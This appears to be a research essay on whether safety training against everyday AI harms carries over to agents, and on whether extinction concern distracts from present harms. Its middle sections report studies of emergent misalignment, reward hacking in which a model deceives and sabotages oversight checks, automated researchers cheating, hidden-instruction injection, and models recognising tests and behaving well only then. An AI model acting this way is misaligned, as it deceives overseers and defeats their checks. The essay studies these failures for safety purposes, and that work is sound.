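Instructions can close some of the gap. When Gupta and colleagues added explicit safety reminders, unsafe calls after a chat refusal fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. In AgentHarm, telling GPT-4o to refuse malicious requests raised its refusal rate from 49% to 83%. These models evidently could recognise many of the harmful tasks but often didn't act on that recognition without a reminder. This lends some support to the preparation argument, because reminding a model of something it has learned is easier than teaching it from scratch.

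But a safeguard that works only with the right instructions depends on whoever writes them. Cartagena and Teixeira found that changing the instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected. They also found that software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, though the models attempted those calls just as often. Companies can use such software whether or not training carries over, as long as they know in advance which calls to forbid.

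Developers can also do safety training directly on agent tasks. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Plaut, which found that safety training in agents persists through later training to make them more helpful. If that result holds up, chat training may be most useful as a source of methods to reapply to agents.

### One bad habit that spreads to others

Refusing is only one behaviour that might carry over. Betley and colleagues (2025), in work later published in *Nature*, found a broader effect called emergent misalignment. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational. The second control suggests that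 the model was learning something about the purpose of the answers as well as about code.

OpenAI researchers repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on incorrect advice in any subject made the model broadly malicious, while training on correct advice didn't. For example, when asked how to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

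Their explanation has three steps:

1. A language model first learns from a huge range of text, which includes the speech of villains as well as that of helpful experts.
2. Further training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, and writing like a villain does.
3. Villains also do other bad things, so the change affects answers on other subjects.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about two million patterns, known as features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona", usually responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models reduced them. Because they changed the feature directly, the results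 are evidence that it causes malicious answers and isn't just correlated with them.

The damage was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps, each using four examples of secure code, the rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to programming. However, the health advice did less to remove the original fault, and the model trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

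### How far a shared cause supports preparation

These experiments are the best evidence that different harms can have a common cause inside a model. A developer who removes dangerous medical advice, an everyday harm, from the training data might also keep the model from making threats, lying and encouraging crimes. Even someone who cares only about preventing extinction would therefore have a reason to fund this work.

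However, the experiments mostly involved making a well-behaved model worse and then restoring it. They didn't show that extra training against everyday harms makes an already well-behaved model a safer agent.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of harmlessness training more directly by repeating the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. When they trained both versions on examples of bad advice, both became about equally malicious, so harmlessness training gave no noticeable protection. In a second experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad answers. The version with safety training ended up less malicious than the version without it. The second result may be more relevant to agents because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train them, but two experiments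 with conflicting results are weak evidence.

The test also measured what models said rather than what they did. Only five of the 44 questions concerned power, and an answer that expressed only a wish for more power didn't count as malicious. A model might describe how it would rule the world but never take an unauthorised action, or it might take unauthorised actions without ever saying such things. The refusal experiments give a reason to expect such mismatches.

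Later work has also made the cause less clear. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination, which fits the explanation based on characters. But training a model on those pages didn't reliably make it malicious, while training it on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did, so the form of the training examples seems to matter as well as their content.

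*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) argues from more than a million model responses that emergent misalignment appears late in training, after a model has learned its narrow task. Stopping earlier avoided it. If this is generally true, emergent misalignment is partly a sign of careless training, and it is weaker evidence about how faults spread in models whose developers stop training in time.

The effect also spreads unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the kind of task mattered more than the subject, and misbehaviour was usually most common when the test used the same kind of task as the training. Operating tools is a very different kind of task from answering questions, so this is a reason to expect less carry-over to agents than to a new topic in chat. More encouragingly, training that repaired the model worked across a broad range of tasks.

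Agents may be particularly exposed to this problem because developers keep training them for new jobs. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that harmful training on one subject also has broad effects in models that process both images and text. It warns that each new round of training could make the problem worse.

None of this helps much with stereotyped pictures, because their skew comes from the training data. The explanation based on characters predicts broad benefits from removing malicious or reckless advice, but gives little reason to expect them from rebalancing pictures.

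### Cheating that a chat test missed

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted, as when a cleaning robot hides a mess instead of cleaning it up. It matters for agents because developers often train them on tasks that software scores automatically, and for a programming agent, exploiting flaws in that software may be easier than solving the problem.

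Wang and colleagues examined a model trained to cheat on real programming problems. It gave no malicious answers to their 44 questions. On other tests, it deceived people more, invented more facts and more often sabotaged the checks people use to supervise it. The toxic persona feature had also become more active. A company that relied on the 44 questions would have concluded that training the model to cheat hadn't led to other bad behavior.

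This experiment was preliminary, but Breakthrough Journal blames the Hugging Face break-in on similar training, which rewarded undetected cheating. A model that behaves well in conversation can still have bad habits that its developer would see only by testing for them.

The internal feature also gave an earlier warning in another experiment, in which Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples. The feature became noticeably more active once 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's answers still looked normal. Malicious answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and finding a feature linked to a fault nobody has thought of would be much harder.

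### Training against ten failures

The most direct test of carry-over from bias to power-seeking would be to train a model against bias and then measure its power-seeking. A project at Anthropic came close to this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 as automated researchers. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and used the scores to improve them. They worked on ten alignment failures, most of them everyday harms.

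| Failure | Everyday harm? | Final test, which the automated researchers never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Yes | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Flattery | Yes | Longer conversations in which users push back |
| Invented facts | Yes | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealed uncertainty | Yes | Science questions |
| Privacy violations | Yes | Cases under a different privacy law |
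| Help with disguised harmful requests | Yes, and catastrophic at worst | A new kind of disguise |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | Yes, especially in agents | An agent using tools |
| Deception | Yes, and a concern with agents | New incentives to deceive |
| Reward hacking | Yes, mainly in agents | Text games that reward unethical choices |
| Power-seeking | Mainly a concern about future agents | Text games the model hadn't played |

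For each failure, the best method beat the untrained model on the final test. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The work on social bias trained OLMo 3 7B to write reference letters and biographies with fewer stereotypes. Gadhia and colleagues studied the same model's stories about workers.

But Chen and colleagues scored each model in these runs only on the failure that it was trained to avoid. They had tests for power-seeking but didn't run them on the model they had trained to show less social bias. Doing so would take few resources. Researchers could run these tests before and after the bias training, and also after equally long training on something harmless, to rule out the effects of training in general. If only the bias training reduced power-seeking, that would be the first direct evidence from work on stereotypes for the preparation argument.

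The project does have one good example of carry-over from text to agents. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in a document or web page, hoping an AI system will obey them. The automated researchers used three text-based tests to train a model to ignore such instructions, and the model then did better on a test in which an agent used tools. The harm was the same in both settings, which probably made carry-over easier.

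Variety in the training tests was essential. In another run, the automated researchers worked on only one test of hidden instructions. Their best method closed 71% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. It closed 2% of the gap on one of two related tests they hadn't used, and made the model worse on the other. Similarly, three teams working on refusals each improved a model's score on one set of harmful requests, but their best methods barely changed its average performance on other sets.

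A safeguard may not carry over even from one chat test to another. A developer who trains a chatbot until it passes a single well-known test has therefore learned little about the safety of chatbots and even less about that of agents.

Improving one kind of behaviour can also make another worse. In a week-long run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, automated researchers tried to reduce a different set of ten harms at once, including harassment, misinformation and help with causing harm. Of 340 attempts, 116 reduced all ten, but 135 made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, usually only slightly. The highest-scoring attempt failed because the model also started refusing harmless requests.

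The method seems to carry over best. For power-seeking, 95% of the proposals trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses, mostly with a simpler technique related to the one Anthropic used in 2022 to stop its assistant from helping scammers. This partly supports the preparation argument, even if training a model to refuse scammers makes it no less likely to seek power. The support is limited because choosing a harmful move in a text game, as in the tests, is very different from taking over a company's computers.

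An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human experts who proposed competing methods received $150. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that both worked on, although the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. If AI can cheaply reduce any failure that has a good test, human researchers may be more useful designing tests for failures that don't have one. That would be a reason for them to spend less time training models against everyday harms and more time measuring whether that training carries over to agents.

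It would also make mistakes in the tests more harmful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Even in this well-controlled project, 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of the cheating consisted of rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

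### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-designed safety test can mislead if the model has learned to recognise such tests, because it could then behave well in them and badly elsewhere. Similarly, people drive more carefully when they see a police car, so speeds measured next to police cars would make the roads look safer than they are.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at rate m when it doesn't. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, the rate that researchers observe is

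(1 − a) × m

Before training, the model misbehaves in 10% of tests and recognises none of them. After training, it misbehaves in 2%. Two very different changes could explain this:

| | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour observed in tests | Misbehaviour in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Training improved the model's behaviour | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Training taught it to recognise tests | 80% | 2% | 10% |

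The last two rows have identical test results, but the model does five times as much harm in ordinary use in one as in the other. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety when a model has become better at recognising tests, and very weak evidence when nobody has checked whether it has.

In their longer runs, Chen and colleagues had a second AI model read each conversation and rate how clearly the tested model showed that it knew it was in a test, from 1 for no sign to 10 for an explicit statement. Both original models scored almost exactly 1, and the researchers rejected any training method that raised this rating by more than chance would explain.

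This check only catches models that mention the test, so it misses any that recognise the test and write nothing about it. It might also reward that silence. If automated researchers try hundreds of methods and discard every one that makes a model mention tests, they may select a method that stops the model from mentioning tests but not from recognising them.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that some remedies for emergent misalignment hide the problem instead of removing it. The treated models pass standard tests but misbehave in a particular context. A model could learn to recognize that context and act differently in it without anything like a plan to deceive, simply because its corrective training covered one kind of conversation and left out another.

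Test recognition is a serious difficulty with agents, because simulated tools and invented companies are often easy to tell from real ones. Researchers can make tests more realistic, or compare an agent's behaviour in tests it seems to recognise with its behaviour in other tests. They can also monitor internal signals, such as the toxic persona feature, which don't depend on what the model writes. The most reliable comparison is with records of real use, but developers get these only after release, which would be too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

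## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

If training against everyday harms only partly protects people from dangerous agents, the two kinds of work must compete for some of the same time and money. Many critics think extinction already gets too much of both. Buolamwini said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical existential harms first diverts resources and lawmakers' attention from existing ones. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential harm reduces attention or resources for present harms. This causal claim can be tested, but both sides have mostly asserted their views without evidence.

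### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from news articles and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
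2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so the dispute is about whether those are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They are most doubtful that talk of extinction is the cause. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

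The seven researchers conclude that the argument that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms is largely unsupported, though they accept some real trade-offs. For example, removing insults and stereotypes from training data helps with bias, but someone worried about powerful agents may think it does nothing to control them. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the group has some stake in the question.

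Their version leaves out the simplest way distraction could happen. Richards and colleagues, who made the argument about checkpoints, pointed out that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding where to direct it. They were mainly worried about neglect of problems outside AI, such as pandemics and climate change. Swoboda and colleagues correctly reply that more attention to one subject doesn't always mean less for another, but this leaves open how often it does.

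The answer probably depends on what kind of attention people mean:

- **Public concern** can rise for both harms at once, since worrying about one costs nothing that the other needs.
- **Media coverage** has limited space, but an extra story about extinction may replace one about sport instead of one about bias.
- **Research effort** is limited for each researcher, though new people can join either field.
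- **Money** can be spent only once, but the two fields may have different donors.

People also confuse the share of attention with the amount. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 articles about AI in a month, 15 on present harms and 5 on extinction. The next month, after a famous researcher's warning, it prints 60, with 30 on each. The share on present harms falls from 75% to 50%, but the number doubles. A critic could complain that extinction now dominates the coverage, and an opponent could answer that present harms get more coverage than before. The distraction hypothesis is true in this case only if the newspaper would have printed more than 30 articles on present harms without the warning.

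### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the US and 1,500 in the UK). One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

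Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three questions.

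The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If concern about existential risk distracted the public from present harms, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
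|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many, a few would look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

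Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception, −0.42, is the largest effect in the table and just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It would also make sense, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity might still expect AI to discriminate but think it matters less. However, the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more participants.

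The third study also limits how big a distraction effect could be. Before adjustment, its effect of +0.11 on impact had a P of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.2 to +0.4

The same calculation for the other two ten-point ratings gives lower limits of about −0.2 and −0.1. The headlines might have slightly reduced concern about present harms, but probably by no more than 0.2 points.

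### Why headlines can't settle what institutions do

A survey respondent can give both risks a high score, but a legislator who is equally worried about both may still have time for only one hearing. If a committee that holds ten hearings a year adds three on extinction, it has to drop three on other subjects. Those could be hearings on hiring software, even if none of the members has become less worried about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, but distraction in an institution would show up in how it spends its time.

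The experiment didn't include the lobbyists, party leaders and boards that legislators and funders also listen to. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a policy adviser may hear the same arguments every week for years. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may also replace one about bias, and a comparison with people who read nothing doesn't capture the information readers lose as a result.

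Psychologists call the idea that a new fear pushes out an old one the "finite pool of worry". They could test it during COVID-19 because worry about the virus rose so suddenly. In surveys during the pandemic, people who worried more about the virus generally didn't worry less about climate change, but public discussion of climate change did decline. If AI is similar, we would expect Hoes and Gilardi's result, and extinction risk is more likely to displace present harms in newspapers and parliaments than in people's opinions.

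### Searches and followers after the warnings of 2023

People's searches after the extinction warnings of 2023 provide a less controlled but more realistic test. Between March and May, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and a statement on extinction signed by the heads of leading AI companies made the risk widely known. If this distracted people from present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen.

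Swoboda and colleagues cite Google searches as evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady after the warnings about extinction. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of how much a topic's searches usually vary), those for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5 and those for Meredith Whittaker by 0.6. Searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. But interest in AI as a whole was growing quickly, and searches about present harms might have risen further without the talk of extinction.

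A regression can try to separate the two influences. Let Y be searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias, X searches about extinction by AI, and A searches about AI in general:

Y = a + bX + cA + e

Here e stands for everything else that affects Y. If b is negative, then when searches about extinction are higher, searches for the topic tend to be lower than general interest in AI would predict. The data covered 14 topics, people and organisations from January 2022 to late 2023. Of these, b was clearly positive for two (Emily Bender and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League) and clearly negative for two (copyright and AI ethics). For the other ten, the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether b was positive or negative. The most negative value was −0.3, for copyright.

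This is weak evidence. The coefficient b measures an effect only if nothing in e also influences X, which is hard to believe. A televised hearing on both extinction and bias would raise both kinds of search and make b look positive, even if neither influenced the other. Most searches about copyright also have nothing to do with AI. The data make a collapse of interest in present harms unlikely, but a modest loss wouldn't show up in them.

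Researchers who work on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the extinction warnings as before, and Whittaker and Bender gained many at once, possibly because journalists writing about extinction wanted a critic to quote. If so, the critics would have reached a larger audience but spent part of their time with it rebutting claims about extinction instead of talking about bias.

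### Money and researchers' time

Grants to the best-known organisations working on present harms grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant and about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. Over the same period, its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on the 2023 grants before the warnings about extinction.

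Later announcements are more informative because funders had had time to react. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused mainly on present harms, without saying over how many years. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, education and work. By comparison, the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch criticised Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for directing to AI safety was a total for several years up to 2023.

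The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a pledge that may include grants the foundations would have made anyway, and the other is money already committed. Still, judging by these figures, the field doesn't seem to be losing its funding. Alarm about extinction may even have helped the field, if it convinced foundations that AI was important and that somebody else was setting the agenda.

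The two fields also rely on largely different donors. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding research on agents, it would more likely give the money to another cause it favours than to an audit of hiring software. Competition for money is more plausible where one budget covers both fields, as in a government agency or a company's safety team.

There is less evidence about researchers' time, although a trade-off is hardest to avoid there. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of papers on safety and ethics, but their totals for 2020 to 2025 can't show whether one field grew at the other's expense. A better test would be to follow people who published on fairness before 2023 and count how many later moved to catastrophic risks. If most of the growth in safety research came from newcomers, it would have drawn few people away from work on present harms, though some newcomers might otherwise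 have chosen that work.

### A resignation and the summer's agent attacks

In September 2026, extinction received far more attention than it had in 2023. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post on X, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from making the company's technology sound powerful.

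Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, replied that Coxon was right. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

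Similar earlier warnings had drawn far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported more than 170 million the following week.

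Some computer scientists who doubt the extinction argument see this as proof that the media reward the wrong warnings. They say the agent attacks of that summer, including the Hugging Face break-in, got a few headlines and orders of magnitude less attention than the resignation. If they are right, a speculative danger got more coverage than one people had observed. They think this happened because hacks are in the news every day and the break-in did no known harm to ordinary people, while anyone can picture extinction.

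The available counts don't test this claim. The view figures compare one resignation with another, not with the attacks. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August, but few people may have searched for it in August, and the article has no equivalent figure for the attacks. Journalists' impressions differ. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says earlier developments failed to capture the world's attention on their own, while NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) presents the resignation and the Hugging Face attack as capturing it together.

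To test the claim fairly, researchers could choose a fixed set of newspapers and broadcasters and count their stories about the break-in during the two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and about Coxon during the two weeks after 8 September. "Orders of magnitude" implies a difference of at least a hundredfold, so even a rough count should confirm or refute the claim.

A resignation in September can't have taken headlines from an attack in July, so even a hundredfold difference in coverage wouldn't show that the resignation drew attention away from the attack. It may have brought the attack back into the news, since Coxon called the attack a warning shot in a post. In Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, an executive at the security company Quest Software says the resignation and the attack together changed how his customers prepare for hackers. Hall (2026),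 in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts responded to the resignation by arguing that incidents already on record justify tighter oversight.

Present harms may also have drawn attention to extinction risk. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive to warnings by September than they had been before. Lichtenberg puts more weight on public anger about data centres. By then, 77% of Americans in one poll were worried about higher electricity rates. He also mentions "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

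Polling from the weeks after the resignation suggests that fear of extinction hadn't replaced fear of job losses. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes figures from the pollster David Shor showing that about 80% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses in the next five to ten years, and 64% that it could threaten humanity's survival. But job losses are only one present concern, and these figures don't cover discrimination or stereotypes, the harms that critics most often say people are neglecting.

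### Which messages move people to act

People can worry about an issue without considering it important compared with others. Political scientists call this relative importance salience. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. In Shor's figures, AI's salience grew as much in a single week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Politicians respond more to salience than to worry, so campaigners want to know which messages raise salience.

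Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A simple score for each message is

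(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

so a message that people picked equally often as best and worst scores zero. With 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand rules against severe AI risks, including extinction, so they had no obvious reason to prefer this result.

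They offer three explanations for why talk of extinction fails: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. The test supports the last explanation better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but did better than messages about existential risk, perhaps because people understand what a bomb does.

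People were choosing between messages, so the results show that they found jobs more compelling than extinction, not that they were unconcerned about extinction. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, similar shares of people were worried about losing control of AI (around 60%), its effect on relationships (60%) and its effect on jobs (57%). With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also lower the result for the whole theme, as happened with mental health. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than phoning a politician.

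Coxon's post challenges their conclusion that talk of extinction doesn't engage the public, since millions of people evidently wanted to read about their own possible deaths. Perhaps they read it because of the messenger, as a man giving up his shares is a more concrete story than a sentence about human extinction. But reading a post isn't political action, so both results could hold.

If extinction is a weak message, campaigners who rely on it are unlikely to draw many supporters away from present harms. The test therefore gives some reason to doubt that concern about extinction distracts people from those harms, at least among ordinary voters.

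### Status, or the size of the risk

Some people who worry about extinction think the complaint about distraction is really about the standing of rival groups. Few people object that warnings about unsafe bridges distract from unsafe tunnels, since the same engineers usually give both. With AI, different people warn about extinction and about present harms. If the public decides that Yudkowsky was right about extinction, it may trust him more and Gebru less on every question about AI, including discrimination, which she knows far better than he does.

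This is usually meant as criticism of the critics, but it also describes one way that concern about extinction could draw attention from present harms. Governments invite a limited number of experts to advise them. If Gebru lost influence because officials thought she had been wrong about extinction, work on discrimination would suffer even if nobody worried less about discrimination.

Status is a less convincing explanation of why critics object. Many of them believe the extinction claim is false, and they would call a campaign based on it a distraction whoever led it and however much prestige was involved. Researchers could separate the two motives by giving people the same warning about extinction from different speakers. If critics called it a distraction only when it came from a rival, status would be the better explanation.

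Another view is that the dispute would end if people agreed on the size of the risks. If everyone accepted a 10% chance of human extinction within a few decades, hardly anyone would call work on preventing it a distraction, and hardly anyone would want to fund that work if everyone thought the chance was negligible. On this view, people should argue about the probability of extinction instead of about distraction.

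That is good advice, but it would settle the dispute only in extreme cases. In other cases, people who agreed on the number could still disagree about what is owed to those harmed now. Even if they agreed on how to rank the harms, they might still want to know whether a speech about extinction makes a law against discrimination less likely to pass.

### Whether present harms could crowd out extinction

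If attention is limited, reading about immediate risks should also reduce concern about existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi's article reports how existential headlines affected concern about immediate risks, but not the reverse. Their published data could be used to test the reverse effect, because one group in the experiment read only about immediate risks.

Present harms draw public attention more easily than the risk of extinction does. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, though they rated the possible impact of the two about equally. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after reports of suicides linked to chatbots.

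They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This could work if the rules are broad, such as a requirement to let outsiders inspect AI companies. But voters worried about children may be satisfied with age checks on chatbots, which do nothing about an agent running on a developer's own computers. Politicians could then say they had dealt with AI and leave the risk of extinction unaddressed.

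Opposition to data centres has the same ambiguity. Someone who fears extinction may welcome it, since fewer data centres would slow the development of more powerful AI. But if companies generated and paid for their own electricity, that would resolve local residents' complaint about bills, and construction could continue as fast as before.

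## How companies and governments divide their effort

The rules that companies and governments follow give some idea of how they divide their time, which surveys and search counts can't show. A harm has high priority if it can stop a company from releasing a model or if the law requires someone to prevent it, and lower priority if a company only measures it and publishes the score. By this standard, AI companies give most weight to weapons, hacking and uncontrolled agents. Governments have also retreated from regulating bias, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

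### Which harms have thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before use or release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A framework usually works in four steps:

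1. The company names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a known virus.
2. It sets a threshold for that capability and tests new models against it.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before its own staff can use it.
4. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company holds the model back.

Not every company has committed to conditions for halting its development plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such conditions in 8 of 12 policies.

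OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its other safeguards deal with lesser harms, and that it set a high threshold so the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

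Discriminatory hiring software would fail at least the last condition, because its damage builds up over years and courts can order compensation. It would probably not be severe enough either. At the $20 billion a year that one Delphi panellist suggested, losses from discriminatory AI would take ten years to reach $200 billion. If 20 developers were equally responsible, each would cause $1 billion a year and take 200 years to reach that total. Harm that accumulates across many systems, the kind Kasirzadeh worries about, can therefore become very large without any one model crossing a threshold.

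The other two leading frameworks draw a similar line.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improving AI | Severe risks from misuse and misalignment, including manipulation | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Bias | Outside the framework | Outside the framework | Outside the framework, though Anthropic tests for it |

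Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is meant to address severe risks, alongside Google's wider responsibility practices. When the company revised the framework in September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the changes would separate routine operational concerns from the most consequential threats. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity".

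Companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it out of the framework, leaving it to rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. Either choice is defensible, because a chatbot does everyday harm if it misleads one voter but could do catastrophic harm if it misleads fifty million. The disagreement shows that companies rely on judgement as well as evidence when they decide which harms count as severe.

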